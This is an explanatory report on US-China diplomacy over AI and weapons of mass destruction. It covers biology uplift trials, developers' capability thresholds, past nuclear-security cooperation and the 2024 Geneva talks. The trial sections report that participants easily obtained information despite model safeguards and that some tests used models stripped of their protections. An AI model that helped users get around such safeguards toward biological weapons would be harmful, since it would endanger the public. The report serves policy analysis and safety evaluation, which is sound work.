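# US-China Diplomacy on AI and Weapons of Mass Destruction

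## How advanced AI bears on weapons of mass destruction, and what two governments can do about it

Weapons of mass destruction are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. The United States and China both have nuclear arsenals and have joined the treaties that ban biological and chemical weapons and limit the spread of nuclear ones. Their companies also build most of the world's most capable AI systems. The two governments held one formal meeting on the dangers of AI, in Geneva in May 2024. In May 2026, Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to start a new government dialogue on the subject.

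Advanced AI adds to the danger of weapons of mass destruction in two main ways. It can help someone make or obtain a weapon that they otherwise couldn't. It can also cause the leaders of a nuclear-armed state to make a mistake, if the state uses it to detect attacks or decide how to respond.

### Two dangers and the people behind them

A capable AI model could help anyone with access to it make a weapon, whether a lone individual, a terrorist group or a state with a secret weapons programme. Diplomats mostly talk about individuals and groups. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) report that after the May summit the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, spoke of practices to keep advanced models away from non-state actors. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026), Xiao Qian, deputy director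 of a security studies centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, calls misuse by such actors the clearest opportunity for early cooperation.

States are part of the problem too. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers misuse, including in biology, that the American developer of the Claude models stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons* reports that the company described five cases of research that could have aided biological weapons, and that it banned accounts. In The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, Andrew Weber of the Council on Strategic Risks, who reviewed the findings before their release, called them examples of state-sponsored work. Anthropic's wording is more careful, and a state laboratory can have medical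 or defensive reasons to study a dangerous pathogen. But if Weber is right, an agreement that mentions only terrorists would leave out some of the users most likely to succeed.

Neither government can remove this danger alone. American rules bind American developers, but if an American model refuses a request, the user can try a Chinese one, or the other way round. Many Chinese models are also open-weight, which means anyone can download their trained parameters and run and alter them outside the developer's control. Washington encourages open models as well. An outbreak caused with the help of a model from either country could reach both populations.

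The use of AI in nuclear decisions involves far fewer people, mainly the leaders, officers and engineers who run nuclear command and control. This consists of the people, procedures and machines that a state uses to detect an attack and to decide on, order or prevent nuclear use. Satellites and radars produce more data than officers can read in the few minutes they may have, so militaries have good reason to use AI to sort and rank it. The AI system may misclassify something harmless as a launch, and officers under pressure may trust its output because it arrives quickly and looks certain. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system indicated that American missiles were in flight, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, guessed correctly that the system was wrong. It is doubtful that he would have guessed the same way if a second system had appeared to confirm the warning.

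The error could also begin outside the nuclear forces. Xiao points out that one side could mistake the other's technical failure, such as an unintended AI-driven cyber action, for a deliberate attack, and have little time to find out otherwise. Each government can decide on its own to keep people in charge of its weapons, but it cannot make that decision for its rival or stop the rival from misreading its actions.

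There is little evidence on how AI would affect a nuclear crisis because nobody can run a trial of one, though researchers have tested AI models in simulated crises. Researchers have run real experiments on whether AI can help people develop weapons, and these deserve a close look because people cite them for opposite conclusions.

### What the trials measured

These experiments try to measure uplift, which is how much an AI system raises a person's chance of completing a harmful task, compared with the tools they already had. A model that repeats a textbook gives no uplift to someone who owns the textbook. Nearly all the public evidence concerns biology. The main obstacle to building a nuclear weapon is obtaining fissile material, which a chatbot cannot supply.

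The worry grew sharply in early 2025, when OpenAI's o3 model outscored 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, recalls this result as a turning point. But the model answered the questions by itself, so the result did not show whether a person without training could use the answers.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested how well novices could solve hard biology problems at a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Some could consult several AI models, and the others had only the ordinary internet. Across eight sets of tasks, the novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Experts working without AI had also been scored on four of the sets, and the novices with AI beat them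 on three. The models often did better alone than with a novice, so the novices were not getting the most out of them. Almost 90% of the participants reported little difficulty in getting the information they wanted despite the models' safeguards, the measures meant to stop a model from giving dangerous help.

Those effects are large, but the groups were small (ten people without a scientific background and 47 with one), and the whole study took place on a screen.

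In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI models help novices do laboratory work. They recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet and 76 to use the internet only. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants had 39 four-hour sessions to work through five tasks that together resemble the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence. They received only laboratory safety training and a short course on using AI. The models ran without the filters that normally screen for dangerous biology, and the staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

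The main measure, which the researchers fixed in advance, was whether people completed the three core tasks. In the AI group, 4 of 77 people (5.2%) did, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6%) in the internet group.

The trial was too small to show that AI does not help. The ratio between the two success rates is 0.79, but its confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with anything from AI cutting a novice's chances by three quarters to multiplying them by more than two and a half. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. They calculate that, at the rates they actually saw, a trial of this size had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

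They therefore pooled the results of all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI multiplies success on a typical task of this kind by about 1.42, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The interval includes 1, which would mean no effect, but the estimated probability of some benefit was 85.5%. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people finished, which is a reason to give it less weight. Other results also suggest a mild benefit. For 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, more people in the AI group succeeded, and those who managed to grow cells did so about six days sooner. However, both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, and the AI users rated their models less useful as the weeks went by.

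So the trial is evidence against very large uplift for novices from the models of that summer. One of the people who ran it wrote in a METR post that the result surprised most experts and forecasters and led several to lower their estimates of the risk. The trial does not prove the models safe, because it tested only novices, not teams of trained scientists, who face fewer practical obstacles. Some of its simplifications, though, made the task easier than a real attempt, which would also require obtaining materials, setting up a laboratory and joining the steps into a single project.

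The trial also did not test the models of 2026. Participants used systems such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, with GPT-5 arriving partway through. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) examined the transcripts and notebooks and found that, in one of the core tasks, a large share of the AI group had failed before the practical work began because they had the wrong plan. Only 29 of the 77 had a plan that could have worked, and 12 of those 29 (41%) succeeded. That rate probably overstates how well the average novice would do with a workable plan, since the people who planned correctly may also have been more able. Even so, the finding shifts part of the blame for the failures to bad advice, which newer models can correct, and away from a lack of tacit knowledge, the skill that comes only from practice, which many people had blamed. Rodriguez and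 colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes, and they expect that a new trial could find greater uplift.

Nobody appears to have published such a trial. New models can also come out before a trial finishes. METR notes that four new frontier models were released while the 2025 trial was running, and the post proposes running a trial about twice a year to check the quicker tests that companies run before each release. This would work only where a company can tighten a model's safeguards after release, so it would do little for a model that people have already downloaded.

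In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters made an informed guess that a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely if a repeat of the trial found a fivefold uplift. Drew Endy, a synthetic biologist at Stanford University, thinks current chatbots have a fairly limited effect on biological risk, according to Enikos' *Φόβοι για νέα κούρσα βιολογικών όπλων με Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, a Greek summary of a New York Times analysis. He thinks models designed specifically for biological research could change that.

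### What the companies' own thresholds mean

AI developers cannot wait for laboratory trials, so they set thresholds in advance and decide before release whether a model may have crossed one. In July 2025 OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent, which carries out tasks on a computer, and treated it as "High" in biology under its Preparedness Framework, the company's rulebook for dangerous capabilities. "High" means that a model could meaningfully help a novice with only a basic technical background create a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the model could do this, but applied the rating and the stronger safeguards it requires as a precaution.

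Anthropic had taken a similar step two months earlier. Último Segundo's *Anthropic bloqueia tentativas de criar armas biológicas com IA* (2026) describes the test that led to it. Participants had up to two days to write a hypothetical plan for acquiring biological weapons, some with the internet only and some with a Claude model stripped of its usual protections. Those who used Claude Opus 4 scored higher and made fewer errors that expert assessors considered important. The company acknowledged that a written plan is far from a weapon, but it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with basic scientific training. It turned on stricter protections, including automatic systems that read questions and answers and block some of them.

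Anthropic's 2026 system cards, the documents it publishes with each new model, use two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background to make or obtain a known weapon and use it. CB-2 concerns help for better-resourced teams, backed by experts, with novel weapons that could do far greater damage. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that the model had not crossed CB-2. Those two statements are close, and the difference between them depends on judgements about how novel a weapon must be and how much help counts as significant.

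Anthropic says it deliberately made the safeguards on Fable 5, the publicly available version, broad enough at launch to block almost all biology queries, because a skilled user can make dangerous work look like ordinary research. It cites a US intelligence assessment that several states probably maintain offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes.

For each of these findings, the company that set the threshold also decided whether its model had crossed it. Último Segundo reports that two government bodies work with Anthropic on assessing risk. They are the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a part of the Commerce Department that tests advanced models under voluntary agreements. Outside testers can catch errors, but the company still makes the decision. A Chinese official who reads an American system card is reading a private firm's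 opinion of its own product, and an American official who reads a Chinese developer's safety claims is in the same position. Much of the useful work the two governments might do together would involve making such claims easier to believe.

### Three kinds of talks

Diplomats sort international talks by who takes part. Track 1 talks are between governments, and officials can make commitments in them. Track 2 talks are between outside experts only, often former officials and academics. In Track 1.5 talks, serving officials meet with outside experts, usually on the understanding that nobody speaks for a government.

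Track 2 dialogue is appealing because it commits no one. In *From Geneva* (2026), a podcast from the Washington think tank Brookings, R. David Edelman of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology describes it as a place to explore ideas while governments keep "total deniability" about the results. He has taken part for seven years in a Track 2 dialogue on AI and national security that Brookings runs with Tsinghua University. This deniability is also a weakness, because a government that can deny a result can also ignore it. Experts can compare views of a risk, or ways of testing for it, without officials present, but only governments can set up a warning line between their agencies or change the law.

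### What the two governments could do together

Joint measures run from nearly free to very demanding. In rough order:

1. **Share views of the risk.** Each side tells the other which dangers it takes seriously and why. This takes little trust and no verification, though a government that describes its worries in detail also gives away something about what its own models can do. There is common ground to start from. Edelman, in the Brookings podcast, says that Chinese experts are among those who have raised bioterrorism with AI as a real concern, and China's official list of AI risks mentions these weapons.

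2. **Warn of incidents.** One government tells the other when a serious AI failure or misuse could affect it or could look like an attack. Xiao suggests starting with named emergency contacts in the relevant agencies. This would be a confidence-building measure, a voluntary step that makes rivals less likely to misread each other and limits no weapon. The sender has to trust that the other side will not exploit the news, and the receiver has to trust that it is true. Neither can check much at the moment of the call, so the line becomes believable only through use, including for small incidents.

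3. **Exchange testing methods.** Specialists compare how they carry out model evaluations, the tests that show what an AI model can do, usually before its release. This takes more trust, because a detailed test for dangerous biology is itself a guide to dangerous biology. The two sides could share the design of a test and keep the questions secret. Verification is partly built in, since each can try a method on its own models. American testers can also try it on open-weight Chinese models without asking anyone. Chinese testers have no such access to the strongest American ones: MacCarthy and Schonander recount that Anthropic's chief executive refused a Chinese think tank's request for access to Claude Mythos.

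4. **Make matching declarations.** Both governments state the same policy in public. In November 2024 President Joe Biden and Xi both affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. MacCarthy and Schonander observe that what the two sides negotiated was the timing and setting of the statement, since each already had its own reasons for the policy. A declaration of this kind needs only enough trust to believe that the other side means it. Outsiders have almost no way to verify it, because no state will open its nuclear command system to a rival's inspectors.

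5. **Coordinate controls.** Each country keeps its own laws but brings them into line, so that a person whom one system blocks cannot simply turn to the other. Orders for synthetic DNA are a natural candidate. The United States has just imposed new rules on them, according to a headline that Homeland Security News Wire carried in November 2026, and a supplier abroad with looser rules would weaken their effect. Here each side has to trust that the other enforces what it has written down. It can check some of this from outside, by reading the rules and, if both agree, by placing test orders.

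6. **Accept verified limits.** Both sides agree not to build, release or deploy certain systems and let the other confirm it. This is the model of nuclear arms control, where inspectors and satellites can count missiles and silos. A trained AI model is a file that someone can copy in secret, and a few changes to its safeguards can alter what it will do for a user. Inspectors could look at data centres or observe agreed tests, but either would bring them close to commercial and military secrets. Good verification would reduce the need for trust, yet getting it would take a great deal of trust to begin with.

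The order is not strict, because a declaration that takes a minute to read out may do a leader more political damage at home than months of technical meetings. No single control would be enough. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that the research organisation RAND argues for several layers: restricted access, screening of the materials needed for a weapon, detection of misuse, and deterrence and response. Two governments could work together on one layer while they disagree about the rest.

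People who favour talks disagree about how far down this list the governments should try to go. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wants agreements that would probably constrain China's AI development and place modest constraints on American capabilities. The analyst Paul Triolo thinks the two governments could define red lines, including for biosecurity. MacCarthy and Schonander, who report both views, consider both too ambitious for now. They want regular exchanges between technical experts, without either side making its actions conditional on the other's, and would leave red lines until the two sides have rebuilt a minimum of trust. They use the term "parallel", from Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, to mean that each country acts for its own reasons and tells the other what it has done.

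This seems right for misuse by terrorists, since each government wants to prevent an attack whatever the other does, and loses little by sharing a better test. The argument is weaker where a safeguard reduces profits. A country that holds back a profitable model, or restricts what its users can ask, may want to know that its rival is doing the same, and exchanging best practices does not show that. The argument is weaker still for state weapons programmes, because the other government may itself have something to hide.

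## US-China cooperation on nuclear security since the 1990s

From the mid-1990s, American and Chinese scientists cooperated on nuclear security, although the subject touched on both countries' secret weapons programmes. Nuclear security means keeping nuclear weapons and weapons-usable material away from thieves, terrorists and anyone else unauthorised to have them. This is the closest precedent for cooperation on AI misuse, because two rivals were trying to keep the means of mass killing from third parties.

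### The laboratory exchanges

*A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (Hecker 2026) is the fullest account of the early contacts. Siegfried Hecker directed Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs, from 1986 to 1997. He helped create the exchanges and regrets their end, so his account is partly advocacy.

Chinese physicists began visiting American nuclear laboratories in the 1970s, mostly for basic science. Yang Fujia, a physicist at Fudan University in Shanghai with little-known ties to China's weapons programme, turned these visits into contact between weapons scientists. Harold Agnew, a former director of Los Alamos, gave a talk at Fudan in 1980, and Yang then invited him to come back. Agnew agreed on condition that he could see the Chinese nuclear test site at Lop Nur, and Yang arranged that visit in 1982.

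Agnew's hosts asked for American help with permissive action links, electronic locks that stop a nuclear weapon from working unless someone enters the right code. He took the request to Washington, but Energy Department officials refused, saying that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty did not allow such help. Agnew thought this was very short-sighted. This account is based on Agnew's own recollection, as retold by Hecker.

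The officials' legal argument is open to doubt. The treaty forbids giving anyone nuclear weapons or control over them, and forbids helping states without nuclear weapons to make them. China already had nuclear weapons, and the locks were not themselves weapons. There were better reasons for caution. Engineers who fit a lock to a weapon learn about the weapon, and a government that trusts its locks may keep more weapons ready to fire. But refusing to help also carried a risk, because a Chinese missile launched without orders could have killed Americans. In 1994 Hecker and his colleagues suggested that China might by then have got help with the locks from Russia, in which case the refusal had only caused a delay.

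A formal programme began in July 1994, when Robert Einhorn of the State Department asked the Energy Department to set up exchanges between its weapons laboratories and their Chinese counterparts. Prindle (1998), a project manager at Sandia, describes the programme in *The U.S.-China Lab-to-Lab Technical Exchange Program*. The American laboratories were Sandia, Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore. Their main Chinese partner was the China Academy of Engineering Physics, which designs the country's nuclear weapons. The China Institute of Atomic Energy, a civilian body, also took part. Government officials stayed out of the exchanges but supervised them closely, and six American agencies sat on the oversight group. The programme sent no American money to China, unlike the larger one that helped Russia secure its nuclear sites after the Soviet collapse.

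American and Chinese scientists discussed how to guard and account for nuclear material, how to monitor a ban on nuclear tests, and how to control exports. In August 1997, Americans explained to Chinese weapons scientists how US laboratories help their government decide which technologies to control. China issued new rules on nuclear exports the same week.

The largest project was a mid-1998 demonstration near Beijing of how to protect a room containing real nuclear material. Under the plan Prindle describes, the Chinese provided the room, the material and the instruments for measuring it, and the Americans provided sensors, an alarm display and accounting software. The aim was to show Chinese officials how the parts worked as one system.

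Both sides also limited what they shared. The Americans proposed comparing seismic signals from mines in the two countries, which would have helped monitors tell a mine blast from a nuclear test. The institute that had run China's tests declined, fearing that the data would help outsiders work out the size of past nuclear explosions. Hecker and the Chinese academy wanted broad scientific cooperation, but Washington kept the programme narrow because it feared espionage. In October 1994, the academy carried out a nuclear test at Lop Nur while it was hosting Hecker and four colleagues, though Hecker didn't know about the test at the time. Both countries continued to improve their weapons while cooperating on guarding nuclear material.

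### The Cox Report and the two missing words

In 1998, the US House of Representatives set up a committee under Republican congressman Christopher Cox to investigate whether American satellite companies had passed missile technology to China. The committee later widened its inquiry to the nuclear laboratories. In 1995, an informant had given the CIA evidence that China held details of several American warheads, including the W88, which submarines carry. The committee completed its classified report in January 1999. One part of it, *PRC Theft of U.S. Nuclear Warhead Design*, claims that China had stolen secrets about all the most advanced American thermonuclear warheads, and lists "extensive interactions" with laboratory scientists among China's methods.

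In March 1999, The New York Times reported that investigators suspected a Los Alamos scientist of spying for China. Two days later, the government announced that it had fired the scientist, Wen Ho Lee. Prosecutors never charged him with espionage, and he eventually pleaded guilty to one count of mishandling restricted information.

A panel under Admiral David Jeremiah, whose findings Hecker summarises, agreed with the committee that China had obtained classified warhead information by espionage, and concluded that this had probably sped up some of its work. But the panel thought China was more likely to have used the information to guide its own designs than to copy American ones, and it urged the government to weigh the value of scientific contacts. *Cox report and the US-China arms control technical exchange program*, a reply to the committee, maintains that elaborate controls had governed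 the exchanges from the start. This does not rule out that secrets were passed in conversation during the exchanges, which ended before anyone had settled the question.

American agencies and Congress discouraged further contact, and the Chinese government cut off the laboratories. When Hecker tried to revive the programme in 2004, General Qian Shaojun, who ran China's nuclear weapons research, wanted a letter from Washington stating that the past cooperation had been legal and mutually beneficial. Linton Brooks headed the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department responsible for the weapons laboratories. He favoured resuming the programme and could get colleagues to agree to "legal", but not to "mutually beneficial". The wording mattered personally to Chinese scientists because many people in China, seemingly even some of the heroes' relatives, had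 come to believe that the heroes of the country's nuclear programme were copyists.

Neither the Bush nor the Obama administration signed such a letter. In 2014, the physicist Hui Zhang was still arguing for a fresh start with less sensitive work, according to Nextgov's *U.S.-China Nuclear Security Exchanges Hampered by Lingering Suspicions* (2014).

### The centre in Beijing

Civilian cooperation continued. Before the 2008 Olympics, American laboratories and Chinese agencies improved the protection of radioactive material at 11 facilities near the venues. In January 2011, during a state visit by President Hu Jintao, the White House announced an agreement to set up a nuclear security training centre in China. Construction began in December 2013, according to China-US Focus' *China-U.S. Nuclear Security Center Starts Operation* (2016), and the centre opened in Beijing on 18 March 2016.

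The Chinese and US governments both paid for the China-US nuclear security centre. It can train about 2,000 people a year from China and other Asia-Pacific countries, according to Xinhua's *China-US nuclear security center goes online* (2016). The training covers the physical protection of nuclear sites and how to track and account for nuclear material. The centre also demonstrates new equipment. Ernest Moniz, then US Energy Secretary, said that five American laboratories were involved (Dong, *Nuclear training center on display*, 2016).

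The gap left by the Cox Report remained. In the Belfer Center's *Towards Deeper U.S.-China Nuclear Security Cooperation* (2016), Hui Zhang noted that the two countries had made progress in every area except the military one, arguably the most important. Hecker believes that better methods still reached Chinese weapons sites through the civilian institute, but he admits that the Americans aren't sure how much the weapons complex adopted, because they had lost direct contact with it.

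### One kilogram of uranium in Ghana

The clearest success took place in Africa. China had designed the Miniature Neutron Source Reactor, a small research reactor for teaching and training. *Supporting Nuclear Non-Proliferation* (Africa Prime News, 2017), a reprint of an article by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the international nuclear inspectorate, lists nine of these reactors. Four are in China, and Ghana, Iran, Nigeria, Pakistan and Syria have one each.

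The reactor in Accra, Ghana's capital, ran on weapons-grade uranium, enriched to 90.2% according to Nuclear Engineering International. Uranium enriched to less than 20% cannot be used in a bomb without further enrichment. Converting a reactor means designing a new core that does the same work with this safer fuel, then removing the old core.

The IAEA began a research project in 2006 to find out whether conversion was technically possible. China converted its own prototype first. Ghana asked for help in 2014, and China took on the work because it had built the reactor. The project cost more than $20 million. American, Chinese, Ghanaian and IAEA experts analysed whether the new core would work safely, and the IAEA sent review missions. The old core was removed in August 2016, according to World Nuclear News' *Ghanaian research reactor now set to run on LEU*. A reporter for the Rainforest Journalism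 Fund watched Li Yiguo, a physicist from the China Institute of Atomic Energy, lead the refuelling, which the team finished on 13 July 2017. On 28 August, about one kilogram of highly enriched uranium, the last known to be in Ghana, left for China (NNSA, 2017).

The parties could check this for themselves. China knew what fuel it had supplied, and American experts had worked on the conversion alongside the Chinese and Ghanaians. IAEA photographs described by Graphic Online show the transport cask being loaded onto an aircraft in Ghana and unloaded in China. Specialists can weigh uranium and measure its enrichment, and IAEA inspectors can keep checking the fuel in Accra. What China did with the old uranium afterwards mattered much less, since one more kilogram makes no difference to a state with its own nuclear arsenal.

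The highly enriched uranium in Ghana's reactor was far too little for a bomb, and American agencies had by then helped return some 6,275 kilograms from 33 countries and territories. Converting the reactor was still worthwhile because it left one fewer place from which someone could steal such material, and because others could repeat the method. Nigeria's reactor was converted in late 2018. *The ongoing effort to convert the world's research reactors* (Nunez, 2020) identifies it as the last of Africa's 11 operating research reactors to run on highly enriched uranium. Researchers from Pakistan had watched the work in Ghana, according to *Research reactor in Ghana converted to LEU* (International Panel on Fissile Materials, 2017), but it is much harder for an American team to work in Pakistan, Iran or Syria.

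### What is left in 2026

Very little official cooperation remains. Hecker calls military and technical cooperation between the two countries on nuclear matters "essentially nonexistent", and China suspended official arms control talks in 2024. A recent congressional report, *Containment Breach*, accuses the Energy Department of letting China exploit American research, and Hecker finds it similar to the Cox Report. When cooperation with the United States broke down, China's weapons laboratories kept working with Russian ones, as they had since the early 1990s. The United States thus lost most of its insight into China's weapons complex without isolating it.

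Outside experts have kept some of the work going. *Technical Cooperation on Nuclear Risk Reduction with China* (Brandt and Hecker, 2023) describes technical projects that Stanford University ran with Chinese nuclear specialists between 2014 and 2020, on subjects such as protection against nuclear terrorism. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit organisation, has held a Track 2 dialogue on nuclear security with Chinese partners since 2018. The participants met again on 28 and 29 July 2026, at the centre that the two governments had opened ten years earlier (NTI, 2026). In a commentary for NTI, Thorpe says that official channels are down but that the experts still find plenty to agree on.

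### How far the comparison with AI holds

The shared interest in preventing nuclear terrorism extends to terrorism that uses AI, though it took work to establish. When Hecker raised nuclear terrorism with Chinese colleagues in 2004, they said it wasn't a problem in China. Several visits and workshops, and the approaching Beijing Olympics, changed their minds. The two sides start closer to agreement on AI and bioterrorism, since Chinese experts already raise the danger themselves.

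US and Chinese laboratory scientists understood each other's work well enough to agree on a joint demonstration, and people who test AI models for dangerous knowledge could do the same. Some of the institutions overlap, as the NNSA now tests AI models for nuclear risks. It would also make sense for AI testers to start small, with their own country's models, just as China tried the conversion on its own reactor before Ghana's.

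The Ghana project is a poor guide to what governments could do about a dangerous AI model. The uranium was gone from Accra once the aircraft left, but when a company deletes a model from its servers, nobody can be sure that no copy survives elsewhere. If thousands of people have downloaded an open-weight model, there is no realistic way to recall it.

Ghana also gave up very little. The IAEA says the reactor kept its research capabilities with the new fuel. AI developers have no such easy substitute for dangerous knowledge, because the knowledge that helps someone make a pathogen overlaps with the knowledge that helps someone treat the disease. Anthropic's Fable 5 blocked almost all biology queries at launch, which made it safer but less useful to biologists.

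AI also differs from the reactors in who owns it. State institutes built the reactors and state laboratories helped convert them, so once Ghana agreed, the governments could carry out their decision. Private companies own the leading AI models and compete for customers. A promise by either government would mean little unless that government could get its companies to comply, and the companies would want to know how much compliance would cost them.

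The comparison with nuclear security works better for the physical side of weapons-making. An attacker who gets advice from an AI model still needs materials and equipment, which governments can count, guard and refuse to sell. Screening orders for synthetic DNA is therefore much more like nuclear security than controlling a model is.

The export-control workshop of 1997 is probably a better precedent for AI than the reactors, because no material changed hands and neither side had to verify anything. One group of specialists explained how they advise their government, and the other group went home to advise theirs. A meeting between AI testers could achieve as much, but it would share the weakness that ended the laboratory exchanges, since even a harmless meeting could be blamed for a later leak. American officials already accuse Chinese companies of copying American models. General Qian's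 demand suggests that the two governments could take the precaution of recording what they authorised and what each gained while they are still on good terms.

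## The first official AI talks, Geneva 2024

Biden and Xi agreed to hold talks on AI when they met at the Filoli estate near San Francisco on 15 November 2023. Their officials then had to work out what the talks were for. American and Chinese nuclear scientists, by contrast, had been visiting each other for years before their governments set up a formal programme. The officials met to discuss AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024 and did not meet again before Biden left office.

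### What the presidents agreed

The two governments described the agreement differently from the start. According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2023), the leaders affirmed the need to address the risks of advanced AI and improve its safety through government talks. Xinhua's *Xi, Biden agree to establish China-U.S. gov't talks on AI* (2023) reported only that they would set up talks on AI. The Carnegie Endowment (2023), a Washington think tank, called the agreement modest and said the form and content of the talks were unclear. American officials could take the agreement as a promise to discuss dangerous AI, while Chinese officials could take it to cover AI in general, including American limits on what China may buy.

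Criticism at home also gave Biden's officials good reason to promise little. The day after the summit, The Washington Times (2023) reported warnings that Biden could not trust China's communist government on AI rules.

Preparations took six months. Xiao and Zhu's *Opportunities in Dialogues Regarding AI* says the two sides agreed in January 2024 to meet that spring. They held several conversations about the agenda, according to the South China Morning Post's *US and China set for first high-level talks on artificial intelligence*, and planned to discuss how each country defines "risk" and "safety".

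On 13 May, the White House described the purpose of the talks as an exchange of views on the risks of advanced AI systems (*Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks on AI*, 2024). China's Foreign Ministry gave a longer agenda, which it said both sides had agreed to. It covered the technological risks of AI, global governance and "other issues of respective concern", a category broad enough to include almost any grievance (Xinhua, *China, U.S. to hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI*, 2024).

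Breaking Defense's *US, China will meet in Geneva this week to discuss 'AI Risk'* (2024) gives the fullest account of what the Americans wanted. Before the talks, US officials told reporters that they thought it worth opening a channel, but that they were not seeking a joint statement or any particular result and would not discuss joint research. They also said they would not negotiate over American policies for protecting technology, which include the export controls on advanced chips that were Beijing's main complaint.

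### Who was in the room

The talks took place in a Geneva hotel and lasted seven hours, with about nine officials on each side (The Japan Times, 2024).

Tarun Chhabra and Seth Center led the American delegation. Chhabra was senior director for technology and national security at the National Security Council (NSC), the president's foreign policy and security staff. Center was the State Department's acting special envoy for critical and emerging technology. The Commerce Department also sent officials.

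Yang Tao, who ran the Chinese Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese delegation. It included officials from the Ministry of Science and Technology, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, the Cyberspace Administration (China's internet regulator), the National Development and Reform Commission (its economic planning agency) and the Communist Party's central foreign affairs office. Neither government listed its defence ministry among the participants.

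### The two readouts

Each government published its own summary of the talks. The US summary was a second White House statement with the same title (2024), dated 15 May. Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, translated the Chinese Foreign Ministry's summary.

| Subject | The White House's account | The Chinese Foreign Ministry's account |
|---|---|---|
| Risk | The two sides compared their approaches to AI safety and risk management. | The two sides presented their views on the risks of AI, how to govern it and how to use it for economic and social development. |
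| Principles | AI must be safe, secure and trustworthy if countries are to enjoy its benefits. | AI should put people first and be beneficial, safe and fair. |
| International rules | Countries should keep building a global consensus on safe AI. | The United Nations should take the lead, and countries should form a widely accepted framework and standards. |
| Complaint | The United States raised the misuse of AI, "including by the PRC". | China objected to American restrictions and pressure on its AI sector. |
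| Next steps | The two sides need to keep lines of communication open on AI risk and safety. | Both sides remain committed to what the leaders agreed in San Francisco. |
| Weapons of mass destruction | No mention. | No mention. |

The American summary of the talks included a complaint about China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese summary included a protest about restrictions. Neither mentioned the other side's complaint. The Associated Press reported both in an article that PBS ran as *In first AI dialogue, US cites misuse of AI by China*.

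The White House did not explain what it meant by misuse. Geopolitechs guesses in *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* that it meant surveillance, disinformation and human rights abuses. A senior official had also told reporters before the meeting that the delegation would raise the Chinese military's growing use of AI, according to Radio Free Asia's *US, Chinese officials head to Geneva for AI talks* (2024). Either way, the word was an awkward choice, because the Americans were applying it to things they believed the Chinese government was doing, and misuse by terrorists is the subject on which the two governments have most in common.

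The disagreement over the United Nations was milder. The two countries had co-sponsored a General Assembly resolution on AI two months earlier, though American officials said they had negotiated hard with China over the text. The United States wanted consensus without committing to a UN-led process.

### Was the meeting about military AI?

The Americans described the subject of the Geneva meeting as AI risk and safety, and the Chinese described it as AI. Breaking Defense observed that, at the briefing before the meeting, American officials grouped the talks with civilian work on AI safety, such as the Bletchley Declaration from Britain's AI summit in November 2023. They did not mention the American campaign for responsible military use of AI, which some 53 countries had joined but China had not. The two governments' statements at the time do not support MacCarthy and Schonander's claim that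 the meeting "focused on AI military applications".

Before the Geneva talks, Washington had pressed China and Russia to promise that only humans would decide whether to use nuclear weapons, according to TechCentral's *US, China to discuss AI risks amid nuclear war fears* (2024). When reporters asked whether the talks would address this, an official expected them to cover the full range of risks but would not elaborate. After the meeting, The Japan Times reported that officials from both sides had stressed a shared wish to prevent a computer from starting a nuclear war.

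The meeting was most likely about AI risk in general, with nuclear weapons taking up some of the seven hours. It probably seems more focused on military issues in hindsight because Biden and Xi made their statement on nuclear decisions in Lima six months later.

There seems to be no similar report that the officials discussed biological or chemical weapons, though they might have found these easier to discuss than defence. Researchers at Tsinghua University argued in *What Topics Can Be Discussed in the China-U.S. Artificial Intelligence Dialogue*, a paper translated by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, that talks would be more fruitful on subjects outside defence, including the use of AI against crime and terrorism. Neither government said that officials tried this in Geneva.

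### Why it yielded little

The usual explanation is that the two delegations were mismatched. Singer (2026) writes in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* that the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks in detail, while China brought foreign policy experts who wanted export controls lifted. MacCarthy and Schonander also blame a mismatch and conclude that both countries should send senior officials and real technical experts next time.

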